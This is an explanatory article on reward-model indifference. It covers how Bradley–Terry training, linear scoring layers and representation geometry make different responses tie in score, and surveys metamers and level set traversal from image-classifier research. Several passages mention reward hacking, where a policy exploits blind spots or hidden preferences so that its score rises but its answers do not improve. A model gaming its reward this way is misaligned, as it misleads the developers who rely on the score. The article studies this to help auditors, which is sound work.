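# What a reward model is indifferent to: exploring inputs that receive the same score

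## What does it mean for a reward model to be indifferent?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, which estimates how highly people would rate that response. Developers of chatbots and other systems built on language models rely on these numbers because a program can't check most of what people ask for, such as a letter of condolence, the way it can check a sum. During training, the developers adjust the system to favor responses with higher numbers.

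A reward model is indifferent between two responses when it gives both the same score. This is often right, since many questions have several equally good answers. It is a problem when a good response and a bad one get the same score, or when two equally good responses get different scores for a reason nobody chose.

### From pairs of responses to a score

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models, which turn text into a long vector of numbers and use it to predict the next word. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual conversion, in which developers attach a small linear layer that turns the vector at the end of the response into a single score. The score is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, so very different vectors can get the same score.

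The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt. A judge labels the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note that the judge may be a person, another language model or a check against a known answer. The model isn't given a target score for either response. For example, in *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 19,670 pairs, none with target scores, to train a model to score research proposals. Some pairs set an accepted conference submission against a rejected one, and others set a much-cited paper against a less-cited one.

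To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of winning a comparison depends on the gap in strength:

P(a beats b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A one-point lead gives a predicted win rate of 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over all the pairs.

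Now set r(a) equal to r(b). The gap is zero, σ(0) is one half, and the model predicts that people would split 50–50.

A reward model that gives responses a and b the same score predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. Such a split could occur because every rater finds the responses equally good and picks at random, or because half the raters firmly want a and the other half firmly want b. If the same pair comes up many times and a fraction p of raters choose a, the loss is smallest when σ(r(a) − r(b)) = p, so an even split pulls the scores together whatever its cause. A joke that half of all readers love and half resent can end up with the same score as a dull reply.

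### Why scores compare only within a prompt

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) lists the main uses of reward models: providing the reward in reinforcement learning, choosing among candidate responses in best-of-N sampling, deciding which examples stay in a training set, and replacing people as judges. In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average score. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes this goal as maximising the expected value of r(x, y), where x is a prompt and y is the policy's response. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

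Both of these uses compare responses to the same prompt, which is lucky, because the Bradley–Terry formula contains nothing but differences. Take any number c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and add it to every score under that prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) equals r(x, a) − r(x, b) for any two responses a and b to the prompt x, because c(x) cancels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the loss, the ranking within each prompt and every best-of-N choice stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as "logistic regression on reward differences". More data doesn't determine the constant either, since *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated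 reward approaches the true one up to an additive constant.

So if an answer about geography and a poem both score 2.0, the training gives no basis for treating them as tied. The poem could have scored 12.0 with the same loss.

Filtering a dataset, by contrast, does compare scores across prompts, and raw scores work better there than the theory guarantees. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, which leaves the order within each prompt unchanged. They then kept the top 30 per cent of a mixed pool of responses, ranked by adjusted score. For all six models, the average human helpfulness rating of the kept responses was lower than with raw scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest falls came from models trained on pairs, whose loss does not determine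 the constant added to all scores for a prompt. Raw scores evidently carry some useful information about prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee this, so an auditor looking for ties is better off comparing responses to the same prompt.

### The indifference set

For a prompt x and a score s, the exact indifference set contains all responses y with r(x, y) = s. Mathematicians call this a level set. A contour line on a map is a familiar example, since every point on it is at the same height.

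Texts that meet the exact version are hard to find, because a score is a real number with many decimal places and two different texts will get the same one only by coincidence. On the two main parts of Xin and colleagues' benchmark, the reward models gave exactly equal scores in roughly 0.6 to 1.1 per cent of comparisons. Language models that had to answer with a whole-number rating often tied in more than 40 to 60 per cent. Ties remain common even when ratings are averaged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each response with the mean of ten one-digit ratings from a commercial model, and the two models they tested still tied on 27 and 36 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Such ties come from the coarse rating scale and reveal little about which differences the model can detect.

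Computers also make scores coarser by rounding them. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) explains that short number formats store distinct real numbers as the same value. The common 16-bit format BF16 keeps only seven bits for a number's digits, so neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and scores of 17.03 and 17.05 both become 17.0.

The working definition allows for a tolerance, ε. The indifference set around a response a to a prompt x contains every response b to the same prompt with |r(x, a) − r(x, b)| ≤ ε. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tolerance in the same way and treats smaller gaps as ties. A tolerance clearly makes sense for scores of 2.000 and 2.003, where the predicted split is 50.1 to 49.9.

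No single value of ε suits every reward model, because their scores share no common unit. In one worked example, Viswanathan and colleagues set ε at 3 for Skywork V1 and at 0.008 for ArmoRM. Zang and colleagues, who need a similar margin for how much lost confidence an auditor will tolerate, say it has no universal default. One way to check a choice of ε is to use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the score gap into a predicted preference split. A gap of 0.1 gives a split of 52.5 to 47.5, which most people would accept as a tie, but a gap of 3 gives 95 to 5, and calling that a tie only makes sense for someone who distrusts the model's predicted odds.

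Numerical noise is another guide to how small a score gap should count as a tie. Shewale and colleagues compressed the weights of reward models to four bits, a routine way to save memory, and looked for comparisons whose winner changed. For one small model, accuracy on a standard benchmark barely moved, from 88.41 to 88.38 per cent, yet 4 per cent of its decisions flipped. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 88.9 per cent of the flips fell on pairs whose original gap was less than twice the typical disturbance from compression. Changing the number format may reverse a gap that small, so it is reasonable to count it as a tie.

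If a ties with b and b ties with c, then a must tie with c when ties require exactly equal scores, but not when they allow a tolerance. For example, if ε = 0.4 and a, b and c score 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6, a ties with b and b ties with c, but a does not tie with c. Anyone who moves from one tied input to the next therefore has to keep comparing scores with the starting score.

### Four cases

Whether a reward model should give two responses the same score depends on how good each response is for the purpose at hand. A checking program, people, or a stronger judge must assess that independently of the reward model.

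Suppose someone asks "What is the capital of Australia?" and a reward model scores four responses. In this invented example, "Canberra.", "The capital is Canberra." and a confident "Sydney" all get 2.0, while "Canberra" in bold gets 2.6. Comparing the responses two at a time gives all four possible cases.

| Score | Worth | Pair from the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "Canberra." and "The capital is Canberra." | Right |
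| Same | Different | "Canberra." and "Sydney" | Blind spot |
| Different | Same | "Canberra." and bold "Canberra" | Hidden preference, if the gap is consistent and nobody intended it |
| Different | Different | Bold "Canberra" and "Sydney" | Right, if the better response scores higher |

A blind spot is a set of responses of different worth that receive the same score. A hidden preference is a consistent score difference that nobody intended, either between responses of equal worth or in favour of the worse one. Adding 10 to all four scores in the table would not change the indifference sets. Raising the tolerance to 0.7 would put the bold answer in the same set as the other three, and an auditor would no longer see the gap in score.

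In the last row, bold "Canberra" has a predicted 65 per cent chance of beating "Sydney". That is the right order, but the whole lead comes from the bold type. If bold adds 0.6 to any answer, bold "Sydney" also gets 2.6 and beats plain "Canberra." by the same margin.

Real reward models can score a wrong answer as high as a right one, or higher. Viswanathan and colleagues gave reward models the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several right answers because the tournament has several events. Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, a men's doubles champion, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, slightly above Farah at −18.8. ArmoRM gave 0.031 both to Juan Sebastián Cabal, who won the men's doubles with Farah, and to Martina Hingis, another wrong answer, so it has a blind spot here, at least to three decimal places. One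 question can't show whether the 18-point gap between Djokovic and Farah reflects a hidden preference, which would have to be consistent across questions. A bonus for fame might explain part of the gap, although Barbora Strýcová, who won in doubles, scored −1.7, almost as high as Djokovic.

Questions with several right answers are common enough that Malik and colleagues built part of their benchmark around them, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these prompts if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Ordinary training pairs don't teach this directly, because one answer in each pair is usually labeled the winner and there is no label for "equally good". For tests of this kind, Viswanathan and colleagues use the term specificity to mean the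 share of equally good pairs that a reward model scores as ties.

It is hard to decide whether two responses are equally good. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of reward models in ways meant to preserve meaning, on the principle that inputs with the same meaning should get similar scores. They concede that this principle is difficult to apply exactly. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer doesn't change its meaning, but a reader could reasonably give it a lower score for style. They therefore made the same change to both responses in a pair and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. Similarly, "Canberra" in bold may be a better answer for a reader who skims, in which case the extra 0.6 in its score is justified.

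During training, a blind spot means the reward does not push the policy from "Sydney" to "Canberra", however long training runs. A hidden preference steadily pushes the policy towards something nobody asked for. Wu and colleagues warn that this can end in reward hacking, where the score rises but the responses don't improve.

The reward models discussed so far give one score to a whole response, while a process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, such as each line of a mathematical solution. According to Lambert, each step is typically labeled incorrect (−1), neutral (0) or correct (1), and the model is trained to predict these labels directly instead of comparing pairs. Adding a constant to every score would make those predictions worse, so the scores no longer have a free constant. The model can still have blind spots about individual steps, and may give a false line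 of algebra the same score as a sound one, even when both solutions reach the right answer.

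## Why do so many different inputs get the same score?

Some ties are unavoidable, because there are far more texts than scores. A reward model that runs in the 16-bit format BF16 can output at most 65,536 different numbers. Llama 3.1, a common base for reward models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments), which allows more than 10^51 responses of just ten tokens. More than 10^46 of those responses must therefore share the same score.

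Nearly all of those responses are gibberish, and counting them doesn't show which sensible responses will get the same score. That depends on how the model computes its score.

### A flat set for every score

A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, its representation of the input. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, which presents a software library for examining reward models from the inside, writes the last step as

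r = w · h + b

The vector w, which holds the weights, is the reward direction, and the constant b shifts every score equally.

If h and h′ get the same score, then b cancels and w · (h′ − h) = 0, so h′ − h is perpendicular to w. Conversely, adding any vector perpendicular to w does not change the score. These perpendicular vectors make up the null space of the scoring layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines the null space of any weight matrix W as all vectors v with Wv = 0.

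If h has three numbers, the null space is a plane. In the Skywork reward model that Nadaf examined, h has 4,096 numbers. Fixing the score imposes one equation, which removes one dimension, so the representations with a given score form a flat set with 4,095 dimensions. The sets for different scores are parallel. A tolerance of ε thickens each set into a slab that extends ε/‖w‖ to either side, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

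Ordinary language models don't have to lose information this way. The last layer of GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 50,257, one for each possible next token, so it can preserve every direction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) treats it as surprising that some directions still have almost no effect on GPT-2's output. In a reward model this is expected, because there is only one output number. Better training data can change the direction of w, but 4,095 dimensions will still have no effect on the score.

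### Ignored features and traded-off features

Take a toy model with three numbers in h, w = (2, −1, 0) and b = 0. Suppose the three numbers measure a response's accuracy, its rudeness and how recent its sources are. The points (1, 0, 5) and (2, 2, −3) both score 2:

2×1 − 1×0 + 0×5 = 2

2×2 − 1×2 + 0×(−3) = 2

The step from one point to the other is (1, 2, −8), the sum of (1, 2, 0) and −8 times (0, 0, 1). Moving along (0, 0, 1) doesn't change the score, because the recency of the sources has a weight of zero. Moving along (1, 2, 0) changes two features that do affect the score, but one more unit of accuracy adds 2 points and two more units of rudeness subtract 2, so the changes cancel.

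An invariance probe, which changes one thing in the input and checks whether the score moves, would show that the model ignores the recency of sources, but it would miss the trade-off between accuracy and politeness. Tested separately, accuracy raises the score and rudeness lowers it, as the developers wanted, but a rude, accurate response still ties with a polite, less accurate one. That tie may be right if people would accept the same trade-off. If they wouldn't, the developers need to change how much accuracy counts relative to politeness, whereas for recency they need to add a weight.

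Geometrically, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) are the same kind of vector, since both are perpendicular to w. They look different only because each axis of the toy model stands for a named feature. The 4,096 numbers in a real representation don't have names.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that computes its score from interpretable features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any one response. Zhang and colleagues attached the scoring layer directly to the features, so the score is the sum of each feature's activation times its weight. They then had GPT-4o read the texts that activated each feature and describe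 what the texts had in common.

With this design, anyone can look up a trade-off in the weights. The feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.000801, and the one for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877, so about 1.1 units of the first cancel one unit of the second. Adjusting a weight can also change particular scores. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature, the scores of good responses to safety prompts rose and the other scores barely moved. The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, since the largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model.

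The feature names are less reliable than the weights. One of the texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." That feature has a positive weight, so some of the apparent reward for ethics may be for a stock closing line.

### Can two inputs share a representation?

Two inputs practically never have exactly the same h, even though a transformer does a lot of processing to reduce a text to a single vector. If they did, their scores would be tied for every choice of w, and retraining the scoring layer could not separate them.

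*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. For any two different texts, the squared distance between their final representations is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. One can construct weights that give the two texts different representations, so the function isn't zero everywhere. A randomly initialized network therefore separates the texts with probability one, and the paper also proves that gradient descent doesn't undo this.

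Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the representations of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.620 apart. The theorem is about language models, but it very probably applies to reward models too, because a reward model is nearly the same network with a different last layer, and developers train it by the same method.

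Near-sharing is another matter. For a linear scoring layer,

|r − r′| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h − h′‖

so any two inputs whose representations lie within ε/‖w‖ of each other tie within the tolerance, whichever way w points. Training could make w longer to pull them apart, but that would magnify every other difference along w too.

Some different inputs have very similar representations inside a model. *TIDE* (2026) measured the distance between representations of sentences that differ in a single token, using 150 templates and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The distances stayed small until the last few layers, and for numbers they were small even in the last one. If this holds in reward models, a solution with one wrong number could plausibly get almost the same score as the correct solution. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that, under certain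 conditions, the representations of two slightly different texts get closer as the texts get longer, until the difference is lost to rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic.

Rounding also matters. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) counted pairs of prompts whose representations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were within 0.01 of each other. At full precision, such pairs appeared only in the early layers. With activations rounded to four bits, they appeared throughout the network and increased sharply in the last third. Rounding the weights seems to have less effect, since Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared representations in models with 4-bit weights.

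For images, there is a neat proposition about what a representation loses. Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, trained a fast image generator to imitate a slow one. Their reward is the similarity between the two generators' images, after fixed encoders have turned each image into a shorter vector. Suppose an encoder f turns an image of D numbers into a vector of d numbers, with d smaller than D. At any image I there are then at least D − d independent directions v in which f doesn't change to first order, and along each of them

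R(I + tv) = R(I) + o(t)

where o(t) is an error that shrinks faster than the step t. The proof is the chain rule: the reward depends on the image only through f, so if f has no slope in some direction, the reward has none either. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, so an encoder with, say, 1,000 outputs would leave at least 11,288 such directions.

Along these directions, unlike in the toy model's trade-offs, the encoder discards information before the vectors are compared, so choosing another target image or similarity measure wouldn't recover it. A second encoder helps only in directions where its own output changes. The proposition covers small changes to images, scored by encoders not trained on human preferences. It doesn't transfer directly to text, where edits can't be arbitrarily small.

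When a real reward model gives two different responses the same score, the cause may be the representation or the scoring layer. In the cases that *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) examined, it was the scoring layer. A later Skywork model gave responses with opposite content the same or nearly the same score, although their representations were clearly separated.

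Li and colleagues then tested whether the representations contained useful information that the scores had lost. For each group of eight responses to a prompt, they adjusted the scores so that responses with similar representations got similar scores. This can give two tied responses different scores if one has a representation similar to those of high-scoring responses and the other has one similar to those of low-scoring responses. Training chatbots on the adjusted scores raised their win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended questions, by up to 6.3 percentage points. Grouping responses by similar scores instead produced little or no gain, and shuffling the representations among the responses produced worse results than making no adjustment.

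This is fairly good but indirect evidence that h contained the information and the scoring layer dropped it. The experiment measured how a language-model judge rated the trained chatbots, not whether the adjustment broke ties correctly.

### When no score can fit the preferences

A perfect representation wouldn't get rid of all ties, because people's preferences sometimes can't be turned into scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses to one prompt. Raters prefer response 1 to response 2 two thirds of the time, 2 to 3 two thirds of the time, and 3 to 1 two thirds of the time. Three raters who each rank the responses consistently, as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, will produce this pattern.

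Suppose three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A coarse representation that keeps only the first feature makes responses 1 and 3 identical. The model must then predict that each beats the other half the time, although response 1 beats response 3 only a third of the time.

A representation that keeps both features separates all three responses, and now the cycle gets in the way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of two thirds requires a score gap of log 2, about 0.69. Going around the cycle, the three gaps would have to add up to 2.08. But the gaps between any three scores, taken in a circle, add up to zero:

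(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0

Since the three responses are in exactly the same position, the best the model can do is give them all the same score, even though the representation has lost no information.

Dong and colleagues turn this into a general result about the excess loss, meaning how much worse a reward model does than a predictor that knows every true preference rate. Write p for the true rate at which one response beats another, and p̃ for the average of p over all the pairs that the representation can't distinguish from this one. Then

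excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr))]

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability is from another, E is the average over pairs and Δr is the score gap. The first term is the cost of merging responses. The second is the cost of forcing the remaining preferences into a single score. A finer representation shrinks the first term and tends to raise the second, since it exposes more cycles.

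In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot conversations, the two terms changed as predicted. The total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size, and Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal.

If the scoring function can take any form, a finer representation can't make the best achievable total worse, because the function can always reproduce the scores it gave with a coarser one. In the three-response example, the total is about 0.057 per comparison with either representation. When a richer representation does worse, the scoring function must be restricted or imperfectly fitted, since cycles alone can't cause this. A transformer at full precision also separates all texts, which strictly speaking makes the first term zero. The result is therefore more useful for explaining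 where a tie came from than as a reason to prefer small representations. If a tie comes from a cycle, a larger model that still gives each response a single score won't remove it.

### Reading "ignored" off the weights

Since w is available for any open reward model, we can check whether the direction that represents a concept is perpendicular to it. If it is, that does not necessarily mean the concept has no effect on the score.

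Nadaf measured the cosine between w and the directions for six concepts, taking each direction from pairs of contrasting responses. In the Skywork model, the cosines ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. A cosine of 0 would mean the direction is perpendicular to w, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically gets about 0.016, so none of the six looks irrelevant to the score. But the cosine for confidence was 0.261, almost the same as for hedging, even though the two concepts are close to opposites. The extracted directions probably share something else that w rewards, so the labels overstate how well each direction isolates its concept.

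In ArmoRM, the other model Nadaf studied, no cosine was larger than 0.080. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives separately and mixes them in proportions that depend on the prompt. It therefore has no single w, and the library uses the average of the 19 directions instead. A concept could be perpendicular to that average and still strongly affect the score for some prompts.

The library can also split a score over the layers of the network. A transformer builds its final vector by addition. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately, and both add a vector to a running total:

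h = h(start) + attention₁ + MLP₁ + … + attention₃₂ + MLP₃₂

Linear attribution takes the product of w with each term, which splits the score into 64 contributions, plus one for the starting vector and the constant b. In the Skywork model, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions for nearly every pair of responses.

Nadaf used activation patching to test whether these parts mattered. This method runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one part's output with its output for the rejected response, and measures how far the score moves. Patching and attribution gave very different results. For one pair about helpfulness, attribution ranked the last MLP highest, at 5.60 points, followed by the two MLPs before it. Patching ranked the first MLP highest, at 30.31 points, and the late MLPs had almost no effect.

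The Spearman rank correlation between the two methods across the 64 parts averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Nadaf ran the library on about 695 pairs per model, but patching all the parts takes half an hour per pair, and these correlations come from only three pairs per model. That is enough to show that attribution can fail as a guide to causes, but not to estimate how often it does.

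Nadaf attributes this to redundancy in the network. If one late MLP is missing, parallel paths make up for it, but later layers can't replace what the first layers do. Patching is also an imperfect measure. Grant and colleagues show that common interventions of this kind often push activations away from those the network produces naturally, which can switch on otherwise dormant pathways. The 30.31 points may be an example, since the average gap between preferred and rejected responses about helpfulness was only 6.4.

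Even at the end of the network, a feature with a weight of zero can still affect the score. Transformers usually normalize the vector, rescaling it to a standard size, just before the last layer. Suppose the toy model first divides each vector by its length. The points (1, 0, 5) and (2, 2, −3) then score 0.39 and 0.49 instead of 2 and 2. The third number still has a weight of zero, but it makes the vector longer, so dividing by the length shrinks the other two numbers more.

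*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes neurons that work like this. They write almost entirely into directions the last layer ignores, so they lengthen the activation vector without directly changing the output. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the same sort of neuron has almost no effect in GPT-2 models without normalization.

The weights therefore reliably show only how the last step treats a finished, normalized vector, not whether the model ignores a feature of the text. An early layer may contribute nothing along w and still determine what the later layers add. To claim that a reward model ignores a feature, an auditor has to change that feature in the text and score the text again.

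### Points that no text reaches

The flat set is also much bigger than the set of responses anyone could write. It has 4,095 dimensions and infinitely many points, but only finitely many texts fit into a model's context window, and each text produces one point. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) calls the points that no text produces "holes". It proves that if a randomly chosen vector is added to a language model's activations, the probability that the result matches the activations of any real text is zero.

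In the toy model, moving from (1, 0, 5) to (1, 0, 5.001) keeps the score at exactly 2. Text can't be varied this finely, so most points with the same score don't correspond to any response. If scores within a tolerance count as tied, the slab around a score does contain real texts, but we can't tell from the weights which ones, or whether any of them differ in a way that people would care about. Finding out requires a search through actual texts, such as level set traversal, which moves from one tied input to the next.

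## How can equally scored inputs be traced from one to another?

Level set traversal comes from research on image classifiers, networks that assign a photo to one of a fixed list of classes. In the 2010s, most of this research dealt with networks that are too sensitive, where a change too small for people to notice can turn a right label into a wrong one. A smaller line of work studied the opposite failure, where the output stays the same even though the photo has changed completely.

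### Running a classifier backwards

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that can run in reverse. An ordinary classifier discards information at many of its layers, so there is no direct way back from an output to the images that produce it. Their network turns an image of d numbers into d other numbers without losing any information. The first 1,000 of the new numbers are the scores for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, and the rest play no part in the classification.

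This makes it easy to construct two images with the same output. Take the class scores of image A, attach the unused numbers of image B, and run the network in reverse:

x = F⁻¹(class scores of A, unused numbers of B)

The new image looks like B but gets exactly the same probabilities as A for all 1,000 classes. Jacobsen and colleagues could match practically any picture to any output this way. Their network was about as accurate as others of its day, with 29.5 per cent of its first guesses wrong, against 30.4 per cent for the widely used ResNet-18. They found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152 when they used gradient descent to adjust one image until its class scores nearly matched those of another, so reversibility wasn't the cause.

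Even a highly accurate network can give the same prediction for inputs from different classes. In a toy task with points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 10, a network classified every point correctly. Researchers could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

They blame cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize in training. Once a network predicts the label well from a few features, using the others barely lowers this loss. The Bradley–Terry loss is also a form of cross-entropy, so reward models could easily have the same problem.

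### Metamers

Color scientists call two lights metamers if they contain different wavelengths but look identical. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for two inputs that produce nearly the same activations at some stage of a network.

To make a metamer, researchers start with a photo, say of an elephant, and an image of random noise. They run both through a neural network up to a chosen stage and measure the distance between the two sets of activations. Gradient descent then changes the noise image's pixels, while the network's weights stay fixed, until the distance is close to zero. The metamer counts as a success only if its activations match the photo's far more closely than the activations of two random photos match each other, and if the network puts it in the same class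 as the original photo.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did worse on metamers from later stages, and for the last stages their answers were close to chance (about 6 per cent). The networks classified the same metamers as easily as the original photos. This held for all ten image networks, and many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. Listeners' recognition also fell sharply on metamers from two speech networks, where they had to identify a word out of 793.

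Much of what a network ignores seems to be specific to that network. Feather and colleagues found that if other networks could recognize a network's metamers, people usually could too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) therefore matched each metamer to several networks at once, switching from one to the next every ten steps. With groups of convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters, even late-stage metamers were recognizable. With groups of vision transformers they weren't, and transformers with extra training against small disturbances produced natural-looking images that other networks often put in the wrong class. This study measured recognition with classifiers instead of people, so it is weaker evidence about human perception than the study by Feather and colleagues.

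In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) measured how far a tie carries over from one kind of network to another. They used 80 networks from 15 families to build models that predict a person's brain activity from an image. They then made 9,000 metamers, each of which leaves one family's predictions nearly unchanged. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photos, the mean error was 0.087 within the family that produced the metamer and 0.413 in the other families.

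One way to check a tie in one reward model is to score the same pair with a reward model from a different family. If the second model scores the two inputs very differently, the tie is probably a quirk of the first. If both models tie, they may still share a fault that comes from similar training data.

### Walking along a level set

Metamer generation produces a matching input but doesn't show what lies between the two. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Level Set Traversal, which starts at one image and moves towards another while keeping the network's confidence in the first image's class nearly constant.

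The method relies on the gradient, a vector that lists how fast the output changes as each input number changes. A path that keeps the output constant must always run at right angles to the gradient. The proof takes two lines. Let γ(t) be any smooth path through inputs that all have the output c. Then

f(γ(t)) = c for every t

∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t) = 0

The second line is the derivative of the first, and γ′(t) is the direction of travel. A color photo of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so wherever the gradient isn't zero, there are 150,527 independent directions at right angles to the gradient. The target image determines which direction to take.

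With a photo of a goose as the source and one of a Scottish terrier as the target, each round goes as follows:

1. Subtract the current image x from the target, which gives the difference Δ.
2. Compute the gradient g and remove the part of Δ that lies along it: Δ⊥ = Δ − (g · Δ / ‖g‖²) g.
3. Move x by 1 per cent of Δ⊥.
4. Nudge x along the gradient, by at most 0.002 per pixel value, to win back confidence lost in step 3.
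5. Stop if the confidence in "goose" is more than 0.2 below its starting value. Otherwise begin again, for up to 400 rounds.

Step 4 is needed because level sets are usually curved, so a straight step changes the score. Take a score of x² + y², whose level sets are circles. At (5, 0) the score is 25 and the gradient is (10, 0). If the target is (0, 6), then Δ is (−5, 6), and removing the part along the gradient leaves (0, 6). Moving a tenth of that distance gives (5, 0.6), where the score is 25.36. A small step back along the gradient at the new point gives about (4.9645, 0.5957), where the score is 25.00 again.

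A version for reward models would have to change the last two steps. Level Set Traversal only guards against a fall in confidence, because confidence can't exceed 1. A reward has no upper limit, so the correction would have to counter both rises and falls, and the walk would have to stop as soon as the score differs from the starting score by more than the tolerance ε.

In the goose example, a standard ResNet-50 classified every image along the path as a goose with very high confidence, although the last one clearly shows a terrier. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this with about 1,000 source images and five targets for each. They then tested images on the straight line between each source and each final image by mixing the two in varying proportions. The network's average confidence in the source class was 0.96 along these lines, compared with 0.99 for the source images. They describe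 the level set as star-shaped, with the source in the middle and an arm reaching towards every other image they tried.

The straight lines distinguish this method from ordinary adversarial attacks, which also make small changes to a photo so that the network misclassifies it. If an attack makes the network classify a photo of a terrier as a goose, and the altered photo is gradually blended with one of a real goose, the network's confidence in "goose" drops to nearly zero partway through.

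On average, the final images differ from the target photos by only 0.008 per pixel value (root mean square), so the image at the end of the path is the terrier photo plus a disturbance that people can hardly see. The network doesn't confuse geese with terriers in general, and its confidence collapses if the line is continued even slightly past its end. The walk found something closer to a trade-off than to an ignored feature, because a tiny pattern in the pixels makes up for everything that separates a terrier from a goose. Jacobsen and colleagues make the related point that how such an image is described depends on what it is compared with. Here, the same image is an adversarial example when compared with the terrier and a case of excessive invariance when compared with the goose.

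For a reward model, the equivalent would be a bad answer with some small addition that restores the score. This is a blind spot that training might well exploit, but it wouldn't show that the model gives the same score to the good answer and the plain bad one. To find out, an auditor has to score the bad answer without the addition.

### Does robustness make the sets larger?

Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when someone slightly alters a photo. Balasubramanian and colleagues wondered whether it also makes the network indifferent to larger changes. They mixed a source image with two final images from the walk in many proportions and recorded the network's confidence in the source class across the triangle formed by these mixtures.

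| Network | Confidence in source image | Average confidence in triangle | Share of triangle within 0.1 of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal training | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| DeiT-S, normal training | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.43 |

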